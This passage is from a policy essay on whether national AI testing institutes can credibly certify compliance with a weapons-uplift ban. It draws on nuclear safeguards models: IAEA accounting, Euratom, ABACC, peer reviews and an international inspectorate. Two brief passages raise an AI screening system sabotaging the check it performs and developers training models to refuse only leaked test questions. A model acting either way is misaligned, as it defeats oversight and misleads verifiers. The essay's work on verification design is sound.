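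An industry ministry can offer steady funding and officials who know the companies, but it also puts the testers under a superior whose success depends on those companies doing well. IPA adds another conflict because it may invest in the companies. Sharing oversight among several ministries, as Japan does, prevents any one minister from having full control, but each ministry may then assume that another is protecting the testers.

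The Commission has powers that the national institutes lack, but it also promotes AI, which conflicts with its enforcement role. This conflict would be easier to remove than a lack of authority. The Commission could move its enforcement staff to another department, or EU lawmakers could create a separate agency, without writing new powers. Singapore and Canada would have a harder task because they would first have to persuade their parliaments to regulate developers at all.

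Germany decided on 8 June 2026 to establish an institute, and is considering these questions before the institute has a building or a full staff. In *Germany Establishes an AI Safety and Security Institute*, Pralle, Frei and colleagues (2026) argue for a GmbH, or limited company, partly for reasons of pay and flexibility. Pay affects independence because a body that cannot attract experts has to rely on the developer's experts. J-AISI says that limits on civil service pay make it difficult to recruit. But a company's owner controls it, so if an economics ministry owned such an institute, company status would change its salaries more than its independence.

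### The five bodies on the seven tests

The first grade in each pair is for the written rules and the second is for practice. A single grade is for the written rules, and is used where practice does not differ from them or there is too little evidence to grade it.

| Test | Japan | South Korea | Singapore | Canada | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal authority | Fail | Partial | Fail | Fail | Pass |
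| Separation | Fail / Partial | Fail / Partial | Partial | Fail / Partial | Fail / Partial |
| Outside pressure | Fail / Partial | Fail / Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Resources | Partial / Fail | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |
| Staff interest | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Pass |
| Reporting | Partial | Fail / Partial | Partial | Fail / Partial | Partial |
| State operator | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial | Partial |

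The AI Office cannot issue licenses, but it passes the legal authority test because the test requires power over information, access and correction. By early December 2026 it had held its enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short to grade how it uses them in practice. South Korea receives a partial grade because its law gives the powers to the minister instead of the institute.

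Only Singapore's institute avoids failing the separation test, because no promoting minister directs its work. It does not pass either, because it depends on money from a promoter. Four bodies do better on this test in practice, because no public evidence shows that a promoter decided any of their findings. Japan's institute has no such evidence against it partly because it has produced few findings that a promoter would want to change.

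Japan's institute fails on resources in practice because, by the Cabinet Office's own assessment, it cannot evaluate models itself. The extra ¥8.8 billion should improve that grade once the institute can run its own tests. It gets a higher grade for reporting than South Korea's institute because it answers to a council led by the Cabinet Office, so METI alone could not keep bad news from the rest of the government.

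The AI Office passes the test on staff interests because EU staff rules cover financial interests, outside work and later jobs, and the AI Act covers the interests of the scientific panel. The national institutes get partial grades because they depend on borrowed officials, academics or part-time managers whose other employers may have an interest in AI.

None of the bodies passes the state-operator test. The AI Act excludes systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, and the four national institutes have no power over their governments' own AI. The overlap between supervisor and operator is particularly close in Japan, where the Digital Agency helps supervise the institute and also runs Gennai, the AI service that Takaichi wanted more than 100,000 officials to be able to use from May 2026.

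## Where certifying a state differs from regulating reactors

Even if an AI testing institute passed all seven tests, other governments could still have good reason to doubt its certificates. The tests come from rules for reactor regulators, and those regulators judge companies. When a regulator shuts a reactor, the owner loses money, but the government can present the closure as proof that its rules work. It could not do the same with a refused compliance certificate, because the refusal would concern its own conduct.

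Suppose the country in the hypothetical pathogen case moves its institute out of the industry ministry, gives the director a ten-year term and forbids staff to own shares in developers. The biologists then get another borderline result, and this time no official tries to influence the director. But the director suspects that a rival state is cheating and fears that refusing to certify would give that state an excuse to leave the ban, so signing seems like a public duty. Rules about budgets and ministries do not remove this motive, because it comes from loyalty to the country, not from ties to the industry.

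States may also have less reason to want an honest certifier than an honest nuclear regulator. A government that misreports the safety of its reactors endangers its own people first, which gives it some reason to want honest regulation. But it may gain an advantage over every state that complies with a weapons ban by falsely certifying its own compliance.

Research comparing AI with nuclear technology mostly treats domestic regulators and international inspectors separately. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works and sorted them into four groups. The works on domestic safety take lessons from bodies such as the NRC and are fairly optimistic. The works on international institutions often discuss an "IAEA for AI", and most stress its limits. A compliance certifier falls under both topics, since it would be a national body doing a job that nuclear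 law gives to international inspectors.

Measures of national testing capacity can miss this problem. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) lists six indicators of a state's capacity for independent verification, such as whether the law requires an assessment before an AI system is used and whether an official programme has published its conclusions on specific systems. None concerns who can overrule the assessors. A ministry that tested an AI model it had paid for and published a favourable result could satisfy several of the indicators.

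### How safeguards use a state's own accounts

Nuclear law has a separate system for checking promises about weapons. Under the 1968 Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept safeguards, which are checks that nobody has diverted nuclear material from peaceful uses to weapons. Their safeguards agreements follow a standard text, the IAEA's *The Structure and Content of Agreements Between the Agency and States* (1972), usually called INFCIRC/153.

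Under paragraph 7, each state keeps accounts of its own nuclear material, and the IAEA verifies them, partly through its own measurements. The state divides its facilities into areas and calculates a balance for each one. If an area starts the year with 100 kg of uranium, receives 40 kg and ships 38 kg, it should end with 102 kg. If a physical count finds 101.6 kg, 0.4 kg is unaccounted for. Measurement error could explain that gap if the count is accurate only to within 0.5 kg, so paragraph 30 requires the IAEA to report the limits of accuracy along with the amount unaccounted for.

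Inspectors can examine records, obtain duplicate samples and watch technicians calibrate instruments. Where the state has agreed, they can also install their own equipment and put seals on containers.

The system allows for the possibility that the state itself will cheat. Buechler's (1983) training-course lecture, *Overview of IAEA Guidelines for State Systems of Accounting for and Control*, listed states among the potential diverters of nuclear material, along with plant operators and other individuals or groups. Honest national accounting is useful to the IAEA, but the agency does not rely on it.

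For this reason, independence within the state has a smaller role in safeguards than in the safety rules. Under paragraph 81(b), the frequency and intensity of inspections depend partly on how effective the state's accounting system is, including "the extent to which the operators of facilities are functionally independent" of it. A state that let plant managers control the official accounts could therefore expect more inspections, up to a ceiling. For reactors, the ceiling allows one-sixth of a person-year of routine inspection for each facility. Even a state whose accounting system is fully independent of operators is still subject to inspection.

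Paragraph 81(b) concerns only the separation of the accounting system from plant operators and does not mention ministries that promote nuclear energy. The IAEA's guide for national safeguards authorities goes further and recommends placing the authority high enough in government to exercise its independence. It lists how the authority's leaders are appointed and dismissed among the factors that affect this independence. It also cites an authority that moved from a ministry of trade and energy to an environment ministry because of its connection with the nuclear industry.

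In a similar system for AI, foreign testers would repeat some tests from every country's certifier, but fewer if the certifier was more independent. They might retest every major model from a country whose certifier belonged to the industry ministry, but only one in five from a country whose certifier answered to parliament.

The accounting method is harder to transfer to AI. Removing uranium from a building leaves less of it there, so a gap in the balance is evidence that something may be wrong. A developer that copies a model to a secret data centre still has the original, so an inventory of its declared models would show nothing missing. Developers also update their products often, so a model may change after the inspectors leave.

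The IAEA distinguishes between checking that a state's declarations are correct and checking that they are complete, as *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) explains. Iraq, for example, ran a secret weapons programme while the IAEA was inspecting its declared material. Foreign testers who repeated a certifier's tests could discover that a declared model was more dangerous than its certificate implied. They would need other evidence, such as chip purchases, electricity use or a whistleblower's report, to find an undeclared model.

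### Inspectors from a group of neighbours

Some states share an inspectorate with their neighbours, a middle option between certifying themselves and relying on a worldwide agency. The oldest such inspectorate belongs to Euratom, which six European states founded in 1957. Its inspectors work for the European Commission and can enter civil nuclear facilities throughout the European Union. They visit civil facilities even in France, which has nuclear weapons. The Commission can punish a company that breaks the rules, in serious cases by putting it under outside management.

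Euratom would fail the separation test because its treaty gives it the task of helping nuclear industries grow, and its inspectors belong to the Commission's energy department. But those inspectors have less reason than national officials to protect any one member state's reputation. During the negotiations on the non-proliferation treaty, the Soviet Union objected that Euratom inspection would amount to a group of allies inspecting themselves. Under the eventual compromise, the IAEA verifies Euratom's findings as it does those of a national system. When inspectors vouch for a state, their independence from that state seems to matter more than their independence from the industry.

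Argentina and Brazil chose to inspect each other. According to a participant's account in the Institute for Science and International Security's *ABACC*, the negotiators at first planned for the two national nuclear commissions to do this without a joint organisation. The countries exchanged lists of materials and facilities in January 1991 and began informal inspections before they signed an agreement that July. The agreement created a joint agency, ABACC, based in Rio de Janeiro.

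ABACC's Brazilian and Argentine inspectors check facilities in each other's countries. Its *Annual Report 2023* (2024) records 100 inspectors and 108 inspections, and concludes that there was no evidence of non-compliance. The inspectors often have ties to their own country's nuclear authorities. For example, ABACC says that ten new Argentine inspectors took a course at the headquarters of Argentina's nuclear regulator in October 2026. Those ties would be a serious conflict of interest if Argentines inspected Argentina, but they give an Argentine inspector little reason to protect Brazil.

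Under this arrangement, both governments might prefer to overlook a small breach, so a further agreement, in force since 1994, gives the IAEA a role as well. ABACC's *Messages from the Secretaries* attributes ABACC's credibility to its independence and to continuous political commitment and support from both countries. Without that commitment, either country could deprive ABACC of money or staff.

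In an AI version, British testers might examine American models while American testers examine the models that Google DeepMind builds in London. The two countries' institutes have jointly tested China's Kimi K3, but finding fault with a rival's model is politically easier than finding fault with an ally's. The United States and China would have more to gain from mutual inspection but would start with much less trust. Argentina and Brazil had signed a nuclear cooperation agreement 11 years before they created ABACC.

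### Military models, secret results and scarce testers

GSR Part 1 excludes military facilities, mainly naval reactors and weapons plants, though paragraph 1.9 allows a state to waive the exclusion. A similar exclusion would matter more for AI, because armed forces and intelligence agencies may hold the most dangerous models. They can obtain advanced commercial models without the usual safeguards and train them further on secret weapons data. A certificate that covered only civilian models could be accurate even if a government agency used a model that no company would be allowed to sell.

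Safeguards rules at least require states to disclose some of what they exclude. Under paragraph 14 of INFCIRC/153, a state may withdraw material from inspection for a military use that its treaties permit, such as powering a submarine. The state must tell the IAEA, promise that the material will not go into weapons, and keep the agency informed of its total quantity and composition. The IAEA neither approves the military activity nor receives classified information about it. Article 13 of the *1991 Agreement Between the Republic of Argentina, the Federative Republic of Brazil* (Centre for International Law, 1991) sets out special procedures for the same purpose. Brazil, which plans to build a nuclear-powered submarine, had a strong interest in them.

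Governments could similarly declare how many advanced models their armed forces used and how much computing power was set aside for those models. Their treaty partners would then know roughly how much the certificate left out. But a military model can do permitted and forbidden work on the same day, whereas uranium inside a submarine's reactor is not available for a bomb. A study that Hatz reviewed, on the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, concluded that verification depends on technical differences between permitted and restricted systems. General-purpose AI models offer few such differences.

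Weapons-related test results would also have to stay partly secret, since even a short warning about a named model would show attackers which one to try. If the test questions leaked, a developer could train its model to refuse those questions and little else. Foreign governments would therefore see the certifier's verdict but not most of the evidence.

The IAEA also keeps its evidence secret. Paragraph 5 bars it from sharing what inspectors learn with anyone except its governing board and the staff who need it, and it needs the consent of the states concerned to publish even a summary. Other governments can still give weight to its conclusions because people who do not work for the inspected state have seen the evidence. Secrecy does more damage to a national certifier's credibility because nobody outside the state has seen its evidence.

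INFCIRC/153 suggests a partial remedy. Paragraph 8 lets inspectors examine particularly sensitive designs on the state's premises, so the documents never leave. An AI certifier could let foreign testers read its complete logs in a secure room.

Software could do some of this reading. *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) proposes that an AI system screen developers' code, and possibly their experiment logs and research documents, and report only what bears on compliance, so that human inspectors would not have to see trade secrets. The proposal concerns limits on research, but a certifier's test logs could go through similar screening. The paper identifies two difficulties: inspectors would have to make sure that the right screening was done every time, and that the AI system was competent, resistant to manipulation and not trying to sabotage the check. Another difficulty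 is that the most capable systems for this work would probably come from the developers under inspection.

The shortage of qualified testers is more serious in AI certification than in nuclear inspection. Nuclear inspectors can count centrifuges and measure isotopes without being as capable as the people they inspect. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) says that people who verify AI capabilities must be as capable as the people they inspect. This is somewhat too strong, since a biologist can judge a model's advice about a virus without knowing how to build the model. But an unskilled tester may fail to draw out a dangerous ability, and the test result will then look the same as a safe model's.

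Most people who can test advanced models well have worked for a developer, and many who know about weapons have worked for a defence or security agency. A certifier that refused to hire either group would have almost no staff. ABACC's method is more practical. The agency expects its inspectors to have loyalties, so it sends them to examine the other country's facilities.

### Visits between institutes

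AI testing institutes could review one another as nuclear regulators do in IRRS missions. Reviewers could ask who approves a report before publication, interview testers in private and compare draft findings with final ones. These reviews would not require an international inspectorate, and reviewers would not need to see the most dangerous test results.

The strongest reason to doubt these missions is that the 2007 mission to Japan overlooked NISA's dependence on METI's minister. Missions also require an invitation, and reviewers who expect a return visit have some reason to be lenient. Finally, a mission examines how an organisation works, so it might rate an institute's procedures as excellent even if the institute had just issued a false certificate.

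A treaty could fix some of these problems by requiring regular visits and publication of the findings, as Switzerland once proposed for nuclear regulators. Its members could draw reviewers by lot from countries that have no joint projects with the host. The visits would also be more useful for AI institutes now than for most nuclear regulators, because many of the institutes' weaknesses are plain from their legal documents. Even lenient reviewers would notice, for example, a rule that lets a minister forbid publication.

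### Testing each other's models

Under cross-testing, one country's institute would check another's certificate for a model by repeating some of the tests and adding a few of its own. The natural organiser is a network that began work in 2024, made up of institutes from Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States.

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes changed its name in December 2025 to the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, and Britain became its coordinator, according to UKTN's *AI Safety Institutes rebrand to focus on scientific measurements* (2025). The network's founding statement was about scientific cooperation but set no specific mechanisms for it, as CSIS's *The AI Safety Institute International Network* (2024) notes. Members have no duty to let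 one another test a model.

They have nevertheless gained relevant experience. In their third joint exercise, in July 2025, they tested AI agents on problems that included fraud, leaks of sensitive information and cybersecurity, according to *Advancing methods for agentic evaluations across domains* (2025), a page from Australia's Department of Industry, Science and Resources. In July 2026 the network published a guide to good practice, NAAIMES's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), which covers topics such as defining a test's aims and choosing the right evaluations.

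Shared methods matter because two honest institutes can get different results by chance. Suppose a certifier gets no harmful answers in 50 attempts and a foreign institute gets three in 50. If the model behaved the same way for both, the foreign institute would get all three harmful answers about 12% of the time, which is too often to justify an accusation. If each institute made 500 attempts and the results were 0 and 30, the probability would be less than one in a billion. The institutes would then have to look for a difference in method, a change in the model or dishonesty.

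Governments may not allow cross-testing when it matters most. In September 2026 the White House asked developers to withhold new models from Britain, which showed how quickly access can end, even between close allies. The AI Security Institute does not list the United States among the participants in the third joint exercise. In February 2026 NIST said that the American centre would use the network to "advocate for U.S. interests" as well as for good measurement. China, which has the strongest developers outside the United States, is not a member of the network.

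Lack of trust is another obstacle. Hatz describes research on American nuclear safety cooperation with Russia and China that found the more complex technologies required closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Similarly, a foreign tester who learned how to defeat an AI model's safeguards could pass the method to an intelligence agency.

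The members could reduce these risks by testing the model on the developer's own computers, with staff from both institutes present. A treaty could also make access a condition of accepting the certificate, so a state that withheld a model would have to do without a certificate. Foreign testers could examine released models without the developer's cooperation, but customers would already have them by then. *Key questions for the International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, from the think tank IAPS, recommends tiered membership, with a core of countries that have established institutes. A small core group might agree to mutual testing sooner than all ten members would.

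### A clearinghouse for auditors

The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse (IAIEC)* (2026), by Nicholas Garcia and Caroline Siegel Singh, proposes a federal body that would stand between developers and private auditors. It would accredit the auditors, assign them to audits and help finance the system with fees from companies that opted in. Garcia and Siegel Singh argue that AI safety claims now rely entirely on evaluations by the developers or by testers the developers have chosen. Their claim overlooks the government institutes, but it fairly describes most private audits.

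Under neutral assignment, the clearinghouse would choose the auditor, so a developer could not look for a more lenient one, and an auditor would not lose its next job over a harsh report. The clearinghouse could also spread the work among more organisations, which would increase the number of experienced testers.

The proposal offers less protection against pressure from the state. The clearinghouse would be a federal body, and the proposal acknowledges that recent Supreme Court decisions, including *Trump v. Slaughter*, weaken the independence of federal agencies. It calls on Congress to ensure that agencies can still oversee private auditors despite this. But a president who wanted a clean certificate could press the clearinghouse to remove an auditor's accreditation or assign the audit to a friendlier auditor. The voluntary fee is another weak point, because companies that disliked the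 results might stop paying.

Assigning auditors by lottery would make it harder for officials or developers to choose a lenient one. For an international ban, the parties could run the clearinghouse together and require each audit team to include people from at least two countries. Compulsory fees would stop developers from withdrawing their money. With these changes, the clearinghouse would be a small international inspectorate that hired private staff.

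### An international inspectorate

A permanent international inspectorate would separate the certifier from the state most clearly. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) argues that such an agency could start with a limited role and gain responsibilities over time. The IAEA's first safeguards guidelines, in the late 1950s and early 1960s, covered only research reactors and small power reactors. The paper also answers the objection that inspectors cannot track software by noting that developing the most advanced models requires very expensive equipment and a lot of energy.

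This answer suits some AI rules better than others. Inspectors who counted chips could detect a large undeclared data centre, but they could not tell from the chips whether a finished model would help someone grow a pathogen. To enforce a ban on weapons uplift, they would have to test models as well. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (2026) suggests using devices on chips to verify compliance without revealing local secrets, and holding audits when states dispute the result. These devices would probably still be better at showing how a developer used its computers than what the model had learned.

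Some verification methods could start sooner than others. In *Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance*, Krawec (2026) examined 24 tools that the IAEA uses to evaluate states' nuclear programmes. Krawec rated a public database of news, research and company announcements about AI high for feasibility, because independent researchers could build it without anyone's permission. Confidential lists of the hardware in each data centre rated low, because a central body would need the power to demand them. Krawec attributes the IAEA's effectiveness to comparing states' reports with inspectors' findings and information from other sources. The database could therefore help a national certifier's foreign partners even before an inspectorate existed.

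Researchers disagree about how well the IAEA has worked. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) credits its layers of inspection with uncovering Iran's undeclared facilities in the early 2000s and discrepancies in North Korea's declarations in the 1990s. *Dial E for Ethical Enforcement* (2026) attributes the discoveries in Iraq and Iran partly to intelligence agencies and whistleblowers. Inspectors have been better at checking what they can reach than at finding what a state has hidden. In North Korea, the IAEA's own samples contradicted the government's account of its plutonium. The second paper is more accurate about Iran, where an opposition group publicly revealed a secret enrichment plant in 2002 before inspectors visited it.

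Detecting a breach also does not stop it. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the non-proliferation treaty in 2003 and later tested nuclear weapons. States with a veto in the UN Security Council can protect themselves and their allies from penalties. Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"*, written during the Iranian crisis of June 2025, argues that an AI equivalent of the IAEA would not be enough to prevent international crises. That is a reason to expect less from an inspectorate, but it does not make a national certificate more reliable, since a national certifier would have no power over a determined government either.

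The most difficult objection is that the leading AI powers might refuse to let inspectors in. INFCIRC/153 applies to states without nuclear weapons. The United States and China both have nuclear weapons, and their safeguards agreements with the IAEA are voluntary offers that cover only selected civil activities. The two states that would most need inspection under an AI ban have therefore never accepted full nuclear safeguards. According to one of the works Hatz reviewed, the Soviet Union rejected the Baruch Plan, a 1946 American proposal for international control of atomic energy, as an attempt to preserve American nuclear dominance. China might see an AI inspectorate the same way if American experts designed its tests and filled most of its posts.

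Major powers have accepted foreign inspectors when the access was mutual. Under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, the United States and the Soviet Union inspected each other's missile sites. An AI inspectorate could offer Washington and Beijing a similar exchange, with each opening its developers' models to inspection in return for reliable information about the other's. So far the two governments have agreed on little more than a channel for handling AI incidents.
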